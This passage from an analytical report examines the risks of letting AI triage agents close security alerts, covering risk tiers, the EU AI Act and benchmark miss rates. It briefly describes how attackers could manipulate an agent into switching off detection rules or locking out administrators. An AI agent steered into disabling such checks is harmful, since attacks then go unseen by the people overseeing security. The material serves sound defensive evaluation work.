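The second column matters as much as the last, because small changes to a use can move it up or down.

**Query writing** is low risk only if the analyst can read the query. If the AI gets the time zone wrong, for example, the search may cover the wrong eight hours and return nothing, and the analyst may conclude that nothing happened. An experienced analyst will probably spot the mistake in the query. But the tool appeals most to new staff who don't know the query language and have to rely on the AI's version, so for them the risk is moderate. If somebody saves the query as a detection rule, a mistake in it affects every future alert, and the SOC should reassess the risk of that use.

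The risk of **phishing triage** depends on whether staff read the whole queue. If they read every reported email, a bad ordering only causes delays. But the invented SOC's analysts read 300 of the 10,000 alerts in the main queue each day, so an AI that orders that queue determines which alerts go unread. Ranking an attack 301st has the same effect as closing it. The SOC should therefore treat ordering that queue as high risk, like general alert closing, although severity labels already order it and may do so worse. If the phishing tool closes reports itself or tells employees that an email is safe, it is high risk however long the queue is.

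**Duplicate closing** probably belongs in a lower tier on most days, but it is rated moderate because a faulty match could close a large batch of alerts before anyone noticed. The description must also stay narrow. "Closes duplicates" sometimes means that a model closes alerts it considers similar, which is general alert closing. Two sign-ins from the same country can look very similar even when one is by an employee and the other is by a thief.

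Laptop isolation is in the same tier as general alert closing, but the SOC learns of mistaken isolations much sooner because the employee calls the help desk. This makes isolation easier to supervise, and a SOC could reasonably automate it first for a small group of ordinary laptops. But if the invented SOC's agent isolated a different laptop for 1% of the 10,000 daily alerts, it would cut off 100 employees a day. At least 80 of those isolations would be mistakes, since only 20 alerts are attack-related.

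**Rule suppression** is sometimes more efficient than closing alerts, but it makes mistakes harder to find. In Tsegai and colleagues' replay, the encrypted-connection rule produced 276 alerts, 3 of them related to the attack. If an agent closed them all, a person could still check a sample of the tickets, but if it switched the rule off, there would be no tickets to check. The SOC could rerun the rule on stored logs later, but only if it had kept them and had some reason to look. An attacker might also trigger a rule repeatedly with harmless activity, hoping the AI will switch it off.

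Keeping a person in charge of suppression takes little time because these decisions are rare. Five rule changes a week at 10 minutes each would take 50 minutes of the invented SOC's 350 weekly analyst-hours. A mute during planned maintenance is less serious if it ends automatically, and could reasonably move down to high risk.

**Administrator lockout** is the reserved use with the strongest case for automation, because an intruder can do a lot of damage with an administrator account while the SOC waits for approval. But an attacker who can make innocent accounts look stolen could use the agent to lock out the people who would respond. If the SOC keeps separate emergency accounts that the agent can't touch, somebody can always reverse the lockout, and the use moves from reserved to high. A later section covers automatic containment.

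**Log deletion** is the easiest use to classify by risk. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that systems should hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews and approves it, and that agents should run where they can't write to logs. Companies have good reasons to delete old logs, such as storage costs and privacy rules, but they can do that on a fixed schedule without a language model making the decision.

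### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

"High-risk" also has a legal meaning in the European Union, which differs from the high tier here. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while the tiers above are mainly based on missed attacks and disrupted work. A triage agent that closes thousands of alerts a day can therefore be in the high tier without being a high-risk system under the Act.

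One of the two main ways an AI system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act is through its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission, the system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a conformity assessment by a third party. A SOC's triage agent will rarely meet either condition.

The other route to high-risk status is for stand-alone systems. According to *Recital 52*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these are high-risk if their intended purpose creates a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and they fall within areas that the Act lists. Both the severity and the probability of harm count in judging that risk. Critical infrastructure is one of the listed areas, so a water company's SOC might be concerned. But under recital 55, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, components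 intended only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The same recital gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, so a tool that detected both intruders and dangerous pressure could well count as one.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the idea of a safety component further. Under its seventh recital, a system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, improve efficiency or automate tasks don't qualify. Recitals help interpret a law but aren't its operative rules, so they don't settle every case.

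Digital Watch's earlier report, *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, described a Commission document that instead expected AI-based security components in internet-connected devices to count as high-risk. That document dealt with the makers of such devices and came before the 2026 amendment, so it is a weak guide to how the Act treats a SOC's own tools.

Tools that monitor employees need more care. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk areas, includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A SOC tool that flags unusual sign-ins probably falls outside that entry, because its purpose is to find stolen accounts. An insider-threat tool that scores employees by how likely they are to be stealing data is much closer to it, particularly if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions. An ordinary triage agent could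 also move closer to it if the company started passing its findings about individual staff to the personnel department. A company considering either use should get legal advice on its specific case.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III, including the monitoring of workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

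## How delegating a verdict differs from helping an analyst

Log search is in the low tier and general alert closing is in the high tier, although both may run the same searches. General alert closing ends in a delegated verdict, one that takes effect without a person looking at it first. An alert that an agent closes on Monday has a delegated verdict even if an analyst reviews it in a sample on Friday. A verdict is also delegated if the agent posts it and closes the alert an hour later unless somebody objects, because on a busy night the alert will close without anyone looking at it.

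Scripted playbooks also reach verdicts on alerts, but a person has written their conditions in advance. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts also lets it choose the evidence and decide when there is enough.

### One sign-in, handled twice

Suppose the SOC has already connected its AI to the company's travel bookings and a year of sign-in logs when the alert arrives about the finance employee's two o'clock sign-in.

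An analyst using a retrieval assistant opens the alert and asks where the employee is this week. The assistant finds a flight booking for a conference abroad. The analyst asks for past sign-ins and sees that the employee often worked late at night on earlier trips. The analyst then asks for the account's next ten minutes of activity and finds only email reading. The analyst closes the alert, and the ticket records who closed it and why.

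A triage agent chooses to search the travel records and then the sign-in history, finds the same booking and the same late nights, and stops looking. It writes a two-sentence explanation and closes the alert. Nobody checks what the account did next, which does no harm here because the employee really was the one using it.

Now suppose the conference is in Portugal and the sign-in came from Poland, where a thief is using the employee's password. The booking and the late nights still make the sign-in look ordinary to anyone who checks only whether she is abroad. An analyst who sees the booking has a fair chance of noticing that the countries don't match. If the agent treats "travelling" as enough to explain "new country", it closes the alert and the thief keeps access to the account.

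| | Retrieval assistant | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evidence? | The analyst, though the assistant may word the search | The agent, from the searches its operators allow |
| Who judges it sufficient? | The analyst | The agent |
| Who can see an error before it takes effect? | The analyst, if the records are on the screen | Nobody |
| Who answers for the verdict? | The analyst who closed the alert | Whoever let the agent close this type of alert, if the SOC has named anyone |

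Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is the easiest of these jobs to overlook. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built, the model call that gives the verdict also decides whether there is enough evidence for one, but it receives only an earlier call's summary. If that summary mentioned a trip abroad but left out the destination, the last call couldn't detect the mismatch. It could request another round of searches only if the summary looked incomplete.

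The difference in the last row of the table also causes problems in practice. An analyst on shift can't fairly answer for a ticket they never saw. The manager who let the agent close alerts about sign-ins from new countries can answer for that policy, but not for the details of each case, so the SOC needs a record of what the agent searched for and what results it got.

### Why the same mistake can do more harm

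The argument that delegation is riskier depends on whether someone can catch the mistake. An analyst who is still deciding may notice that an assistant left out the destination of a trip, but nobody sees the mistake when an agent wrongly closes an alert. So if the assistant and the agent are wrong equally often, more of the agent's mistakes become missed attacks.

This holds only for wrong closures. When an agent mistakes a harmless sign-in for an attack, it escalates the alert and an analyst sees the error. An accuracy figure that mixes wrong closures with false escalations is therefore a poor measure of the risk of letting an agent close alerts.

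The argument also depends on three assumptions that are each partly wrong: that analysts catch a useful share of an assistant's mistakes, that nobody would later find a wrongly closed alert, and that somebody would have read the alert if the agent hadn't closed it.

### How often analysts catch the AI's mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this directly. The agent, made by Bono's employer, Microsoft, sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial asked 167 professional analysts to label 25 real emails each as malicious or not. A control group of 52 worked without AI, while 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The other 59 got the emails sorted so that those the agent considered malicious came first, but didn't know that AI was involved.

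The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono had to create some. For ten phishing emails, the trial changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these altered emails. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

Of 100 phishing emails that the agent wrongly clears, all 100 get through if the agent closes them alone, about 46 if an analyst reads each one with the verdict in view, and about 17 if the analyst doesn't see the verdict. Delegation thus let through roughly twice as many of these attacks as assistance did. This supports the argument, but an analyst who is still deciding is a much weaker safeguard than assumed, and showing the verdict removed a good part of the protection.

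The verdicts did help with harmless emails. Analysts who saw a correct "not malicious" verdict agreed with it 86% of the time, while the control group cleared 65% of the same kind of email. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict were about as likely as the control group to make the same mistake (54% against 48%, a difference that could easily be chance). Analysts seem to have checked "malicious" verdicts more carefully than "not malicious" ones. This wasn't unreasonable, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time.

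The 46% is a rough figure because it comes from one planted mistake per analyst. The control group read its emails in random order, while the group with verdicts saw the planted email somewhere after the fifth, so tiredness may explain part of the gap. A phishing email also contains much of the evidence needed to judge it. With a sign-in alert, the analyst depends more on what the AI fetched, so I expect mistakes to be harder to catch. A later section covers why people defer to machines.

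Summaries raise a similar problem even when they contain no verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts did better when they wrote the summary with the model, which could save effort and make the text more readable and consistent. An analyst who accepts a finished summary without reading it makes little decision of their own.

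A search that returns nothing can mislead a person as easily as an agent. Suppose the mail system stopped sending logs at midnight. An analyst searches for what the employee's account did after two o'clock, finds nothing, and concludes that the thief did nothing. She has an advantage over the agent only if she knows that those logs often fail, or finds it odd that the account shows no activity at all. The SOC can help both by having each search return the number of records it covered and the time of the latest one. They can then tell whether the search found nothing in 1,400 records, which is evidence, or had no records to search, which is a fault.

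### Closing an alert that nobody would have read

A wrong closure does less harm when the alert is one of the 9,700 that the invented SOC's analysts never reach, but it can still mislead an analyst later. Suppose the employee's laptop raises a malware alert the next morning, and an analyst looks up earlier alerts about her. If the sign-in alert is still open, the analyst can tell that nobody has examined it, but if it is closed with the note "employee travelling", the analyst may assume that a colleague checked it and move on. The ticket should therefore state that an agent closed the alert and that no person reviewed it.

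The SOC could leave its analysts the 300 alerts they already read and give the agent only the rest. But if the agent seems to do well and the company then cuts the team to 25 analyst-hours a day, analysts will read only 150 of those alerts, and the agent will close the other 150 without anyone having changed its settings.

### What studies of AI assistance have measured

Field evidence on assistants comes mainly from one company. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts wanted help explaining or writing commands in 31% of the queries, editing text in 22% and working on code in 11%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the work.

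CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) presents the 4% as a sign that analysts prefer evidence and want to decide for themselves. That may be right, but GPT-4 would have been a poor source of verdicts even for analysts who wanted them, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. Singh and colleagues note that GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts may have received something close to a verdict without asking for one.

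The analysts were volunteers, and one sent roughly 600 of the queries. At least some noticed mistakes, and one stopped using the tool after two wrong answers in a row. But the study has no data on speed, on the accuracy of investigations or on missed attacks, so it can't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot, its assistant for security staff, measured speed and accuracy. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave 147 professionals and 149 novices a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, and randomly assigned half of them to use Copilot. Professionals with Copilot scored 7% higher on multiple-choice questions and were about 23% faster at equal accuracy. But they were 26% slower on the questions about how to respond, possibly because Copilot often took more than 20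 seconds to open. Novices' accuracy improved much more, by 35%, but they thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, although the control group took only 5 minutes longer.

Participants in the same trial also summarised an incident. Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of the 15 facts that experts considered essential, compared with 4.67 for those without it. Despite this clear improvement, a colleague who relied on such a summary would still miss more than half of those facts. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the automatic grader didn't check for unsupported claims, so a summary with invented details could still score well. The trial didn't measure missed attacks, since both scenarios were attacks from the start.

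Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied live operations in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. Three months after organisations adopted Copilot, their average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower relative to a comparison group. The researchers caution that other differences between the groups could explain this. Resolution time also falls when analysts close incidents too early, so it is a risky measure to use alone.

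The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, tested Dropzone AI's agent as an aid to analysts (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). It randomly assigned 148 people to work on two alerts with or without the agent. Those with the agent finished 45% faster on an alert about a cloud storage folder and 61% faster on one about failed logins. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the CSA and supported the project, though the CSA says the company had no influence on the content.

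Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) defines accuracy in this trial as correctly deciding whether an alert needed further action. The group with AI was right 97% of the time on the storage alert and 85% on the login alert, compared with 68% and 63% for the group without it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group 86% and 81%, but only the CSA's figures match the CSA's headline gain of 22 to 29 points. The article also reports that both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. If so, the people without AI were wrong about a third of the time but about as confident as those with it, which is another reason not to treat a human decision as a reliable baseline.

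This trial comes closest to the sign-in example, but two alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate or to learn what analysts do when the agent is wrong. Of the five studies, only the phishing trial planted attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared.

| Study | Design | Funder or employer | Speed | Accuracy | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Query logs, 45 analysts | CSIRO, eSentire | No | No | No |
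| Edelman and colleagues | Randomised, 147 professionals and 149 novices | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bono and colleagues | Live data, before and after adoption | Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Randomised, 148 people, two alerts | CSA, with support from Dropzone AI | Yes | Yes | No rate |
| Bono | Randomised, 167 analysts, 25 emails each | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |

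SOC staff seem wary of using AI for more than assistance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, found that most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Their main worry was over-reliance.

### When ranking a queue amounts to closing alerts

An AI that only sorts the queue can still be delegated verdicts, because an alert it ranks too low for anyone to reach is in effect closed, even though nobody recorded a verdict. Many SOCs would describe this use as assistance because analysts still give every explicit verdict.

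In Bono's phishing trial, most of the estimated productivity gain came from delegating verdicts to the agent. The analysts read all 25 emails, but Bono also calculated how they would have done reading only the ones the agent marked as malicious, since the actual product closes the rest. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, they would have found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations.

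Skipping those emails also limits how many attacks the analysts can find. If the agent passes on 80% of the phishing emails and analysts recognise 88% of those, together they find 70%. The control group found 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono put the difference at 4 points, which could be due to chance, and concluded that the productivity gain did not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of this size can't rule out a real loss, and 4 points is more than the 3-point margin that the paper suggests as acceptable.

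Bono also argues that having analysts read what the agent has cleared achieves little, because they mostly agree with it. In a batch of 1,000 reported emails with the same mix as the trial's, the agent would clear 800, and 40 of those would be phishing. Analysts took about 1.8 minutes to read a harmless email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes), so reading all 800 would take about 24 hours. At the trial's catch rate, they would find about 22 of the 40. A bank's SOC might well consider that worth the time. In the invented SOC's main queue, where one alert in 500 is attack-related, the same effort would find far less.

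A ranked queue is in one respect harder to control than an agent that closes alerts, because the cut-off moves with staffing. If two of the six analysts are ill, the team reads 200 alerts instead of 300, and the ranking in effect closes 100 more. It also leaves only open tickets, with no list of verdicts to check afterwards. The SOC should record where its analysts stopped reading each day, count every alert below that point as closed by the ranking, and name a person responsible for those closures.

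## How often triage agents are wrong, and what the errors cost

A triage agent that closes alerts will sometimes close one caused by a real attack. A SOC that wants to delegate verdicts needs to know how often this happens and how much harm it does, but good public figures are scarce. The most detailed come from ALERT-BENCH, a test Tsegai and colleagues built by replaying recorded attack logs. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the test's attack-related alerts, and the researchers' own design missed 3.1%.

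### Miss rate, false escalation, precision and F1

Recall is the share of attack-related alerts that an agent escalates to a person instead of closing, so a miss rate of 10% means a recall of 90%. The false-escalation rate is the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates. Precision is the share of its escalations that are attack-related.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

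F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low, which makes it useful for comparing designs. But it counts a miss and a false escalation as equally bad, and in a SOC they rarely are.

An agent can have high precision and accuracy and still miss many attack-related alerts. The simplest agent in ALERT-BENCH escalated 134 of the 225 attack-related alerts and only 1 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 99.3%, and its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 92.6%. A manager who saw only those two figures would probably buy it, even though it closed the other 91 attack-related alerts, a miss rate of 40.4%.

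### Five designs on the same 1,247 alerts

Each agent in ALERT-BENCH started with one alert and had to find everything else by querying a live SIEM. It could fetch related alerts, search for records that mentioned a user name or network address, count alerts over a period and look for spikes.

All five designs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the differences come from how each one organised the work. Tsegai and colleagues publish some of the counts below, and the rest follow from their rates and totals. The last row is their design, AIDA.

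| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Miss rate | False escalations, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| ReAct | Picks each search after seeing the last result | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
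| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |
| AIDA | Separate agents investigate, challenge and judge | 7 | 3.1% | 12 |

More computation didn't help the first five designs. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack-related alerts. The evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack-related alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs.

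The researchers read the records of all 6,235 investigations and found that agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When none of ReAct's searches returned any records, it closed 98.6% of attack-related alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that retrieved nothing. Some attacks leave few traces and would be hard to judge anyway, so the empty searches may not explain all of this. But on the 120 attack-related alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct seems to have judged evidence about as well as Direct-Prompt but failed to retrieve any more often.

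A SOC could easily overlook this habit because most of the closures were correct. Of the alerts the agent closed after finding nothing beyond the alert itself, 937 (about 82%) were harmless.

Self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false escalations, while Chain-of-Verification withdrew many correct ones. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had only reread the records it already had, without retrieving new ones. A vendor's assurance that its agent "checks its own work" therefore means little without figures.

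The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody would look at a closed alert again. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two verdicts, and four of the five designs made fewer searches that returned something before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

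### How AIDA reached 3.1%

AIDA splits the work among four components that share a running record of the case. The Strategist, a language model, requests up to five searches. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs them and labels each result as records found, nothing found or search failed. The Strategist must then give a verdict and cite its evidence. A second model, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A third model, the Judge, either decides the case or orders another round, with a limit of three rounds. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it.

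In one case, an employee's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert because the logins looked scripted. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack-related alerts, with a precision of 94.8% and an F1 of 0.958. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. The debate between agents does not explain the low miss rate, because the Judge never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it stopped a false escalation. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone matched the whole system's recall of 92.6% while using less than a fifth of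 the text.

Most of the reduction in misses must therefore come from the Strategist's stage, and probably from its instructions. The researchers told the Strategist that a wrong closure is far worse than a false escalation and that it should try other searches when the first ones return little. They also told it that, for scans, the text of the alert is often the only sign of an attack. This last hint suits ALERT-BENCH very well, because nearly all of its attack-related alerts were scans. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack. They tested AIDA with agents removed but didn't give the five simpler designs the same instructions, so it is unclear how much a SOC would gain just by rewriting a prompt.

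An agent's performance also depends on the model it uses. On the 300 alerts, AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as it did with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, it caught only 9% of the attacks. A SOC that changes its agent's model should not rely on the old miss rate.

### Nearly all the attacks were web scans

Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from web reconnaissance, in which the attacker probed a web server for hidden directories and weaknesses in its WordPress software. AIDA missed 3 of these 220, or 1.4%. The other 5 came from scanning for network services and from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine. AIDA missed 4 of the 5.

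Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five alerts are too few for a conclusion, which means they are also too few to be reassuring. Public web servers are scanned constantly, and most scans lead to nothing, whereas an attacker who gains higher privileges is already inside. The 3.1% therefore mainly reflects the kind of attack that does the least harm when a SOC misses it.

In three of AIDA's seven misses, the log line behind the alert was identical to one from harmless activity except for the time and a process number, so no analyst could have distinguished the two from the line alone.

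The comparison of designs used only one staged attack. The researchers also ran AIDA on a second staged attack from the same collection of datasets, this one involving password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack-related alerts and falsely escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but 20 alerts is again a small sample, and logs from a real company might contain stranger harmless behaviour than those from a staged network.

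### AIDA in the invented SOC

At its ALERT-BENCH error rates, AIDA would escalate about 19 of the 20 attack-related alerts that the invented SOC receives each day and miss about 0.6, or roughly four a week. It would also escalate 1.17% of the 9,980 harmless alerts, or about 110 to 120. Reading the roughly 137 escalated alerts would take the analysts 23 of their 50 hours. If they instead read 300 alerts at random each day, they would find about 0.6 attack-related alerts, about as many as AIDA would miss.

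Only about one escalation in seven would be real, though, compared with 95% in ALERT-BENCH. The table keeps AIDA's error rates fixed and changes only how common attacks are. Attack-related alerts made up 18% of the benchmark but make up 0.2% of this SOC's queue. With 499 harmless alerts for every attack-related one, a small error rate on the harmless alerts produces more escalations than the attacks do.

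| Attack-related alerts in 10,000 | Correct escalations | False escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 (as in ALERT-BENCH) | 1,748 | 96 | 95% |
| 100 | 97 | 116 | 45% |
| 20 (the invented SOC) | 19 | 117 | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 117 | 2% |

At 14% precision, analysts read seven alerts to find one attack, which takes 70 minutes. Most SOCs would be glad of that ratio. But a buyer who expects the advertised 95% will think the product is broken, and analysts who see six harmless escalations for each real one may start to skim them.

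AIDA's Judge also matters more here than in the benchmark. Without its 31 corrections, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts instead of 12. At that rate, the SOC would receive about 420 false escalations a day, and reading them would take 70 hours, more than the staff have.

Running the agent is cheap by comparison. Tsegai and colleagues put the cost at about $0.11 per alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for 10,000 daily alerts.

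### When closing costs less than looking

How low a miss rate needs to be depends on what a miss costs. Suppose the agent has finished with an alert, and there is still a chance p that it is attack-related. If the SOC closes it, the expected loss is p times the cost of a miss, M. If an analyst reviews it, the SOC pays the cost of a review, R. Closing is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × M < R

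At $60 an hour, a 10-minute review at the hypothetical SOC costs $10. If a missed attack costs $100,000, the agent should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. If a missed attack costs $1 million, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

AIDA would close about 9,863 alerts a day in the hypothetical SOC, and 0.62 of them, or about 1 in 16,000, would be attack-related. If each miss costs $100,000, the expected loss per closed alert is about $6. Reviewing an alert costs $10, so closing these alerts without review is cheaper. If each miss costs $1 million, the expected loss rises to $63 per alert and review is cheaper. The two options break even when a miss costs about $159,000.

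The pass at $100,000 is narrow. It holds only while the SOC misses fewer than about one attack-related alert a day, or a miss rate below 5%. Seven misses in 225 alerts are statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. If half of the SOC's attack-related alerts resembled the five in ALERT-BENCH that weren't web scans, AIDA would miss about eight a day, and the expected loss per closed alert would be $82.

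If the agent fails, the SOC doesn't have to switch it off, since nobody read most of the closed alerts before it arrived. The SOC should instead divide the closed alerts into groups and spend its remaining 27 hours on the group with the largest expected loss per alert, p × M. Suppose 100 of the closed alerts concern administrators' accounts and contain half of the misses. Each of those 100 carries an expected loss of about $310 even at $100,000 a miss, and an analyst could review them all in 17 hours.

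The rule also assumes that the reviewer always recognises an attack. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict caught only 54% of the attacks. Review at that rate prevents only 54% of the loss, so it is worth $10 only when a missed attack costs about $290,000 or more. Closing alerts without review is harder to justify when reviewers catch more attacks, because review then prevents more of the loss.

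Developers can build a poor version of this rule into an agent without noticing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small triage model that gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned 0.5 points if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and review scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Under this scoring, a miss is only 1.5 times as bad as a wasted review. In the invented SOC, a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a wasted review, even at the lower of the two prices.

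The model closed 36% of the alerts about kinds of attack that were new to it before this training, and between 43% and 86% afterwards, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the scoring probably caused the increase but couldn't confirm it, and making the penalty for a missed attack five times larger had mixed results.

### Why several alerts protect less than they seem to

An attack usually takes several steps, so it can raise several alerts, and the SOC may need to catch only one. If AIDA's errors were independent, the chance of it missing three alerts in a row would be 0.031 × 0.031 × 0.031, or about 1 in 33,000, a risk few companies would worry about.

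But the errors have common causes. The same model reads all three alerts with the same instructions, and if the mail server has stopped sending logs, all three investigations find nothing. In ALERT-BENCH, for example, AIDA missed all three of the alerts from service scanning. If the errors were independent, this would have been the 1-in-33,000 coincidence, so it is much more likely that whatever made the first alert hard to recognise also applied to the others.

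Running several designs side by side has the same weakness. All five simpler designs missed the same 26 alerts. If they had failed independently, that number would have been about 9, based on multiplying their miss rates.

Canale counted both alerts and whole attacks in a simulated network modelled on Google's. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, or 36%. This left 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection tools had caught, or 31%, with no open alert, so having several alerts for an attack barely helped.

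In the study's best design, the detection stage raised alerts on every account, machine and service linked to suspicious activity, and a fixed rule sent the most suspicious ones to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, yet all 25 attacks that depended on its verdicts kept at least one other open alert. On three newly generated networks, however, the same design missed four attacks. A SOC probably gets the most protection from alerts based on different kinds of evidence, with at least some of them bypassing the agent.

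In the closing rule, M should therefore be the cost of the attack multiplied by the chance that nothing else catches it. Using the full cost for every alert overstates the loss, but assuming that errors are independent can greatly understate it.

### What other tests found

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested another multi-agent design, this time on investigations from production SOCs. One agent assigns each alert to a workflow, such as unusual logins or changed credentials, others collect the evidence, and a final agent writes the verdict. If any workflow calls for escalation, the alert goes to a person. CORTEX reached an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds.

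The paper's data are more realistic than data from a staged attack, but it gives no miss rate. The researchers say they measured recall but don't report it. An F1 of 0.78 is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 36%, depending on the precision. The researchers also report that false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. If that means the share of harmless alerts escalated, the invented SOC would get more than 1,400 false escalations a day and need 236 hours to read them. But the paper's definition is ambiguous, and the figure could instead be the share of closures that were wrong, which would be far more worrying. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

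In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) report missed threats among real alerts from a large company's SOC. Their system writes a triage guide for the agent and revises it until the agent escalates every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. They then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of the same type. It still caught every threat in three of four alert types, but in the fourth it missed 19%. Catching every threat in past alerts therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will catch every threat in later ones, because the company's systems and its idea of an acceptable risk both change.

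One of those later sets contained only five threats. An agent that misses 20% of threats would still catch all five about a third of the time. Small samples are a common problem in this field. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents a triage test of 135 alerts, but one of its two parts has only five real attacks, so a single miss changes that part's miss rate by 20 percentage points. The test also gives the agent a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent can't fail by searching in the wrong place, which was a major cause of failure in ALERT-BENCH.

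Whether models report too many attacks or too few can also depend on the set-up. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models the logs around an event and found that they often reported ordinary activity as an attack, apparently because of odd file names or a high volume of events. Models may report too many attacks when they are given logs, and too few when they have to search for logs and find none. A SOC can't tell which way its own agent will err until it has tested the agent on its own alerts.

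GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better on ALERT-BENCH. Results from longer investigations are mixed. In *LEGION* (2026), leading agents recovered 91% to 96% of the findings that a full report on the attack should contain. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied which logs were available from case to case, and eleven models gathered enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed. Both tests measure how much of an attack an agent can reconstruct, not how often it closes a real alert.

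### What "98% agreement with analysts" leaves out

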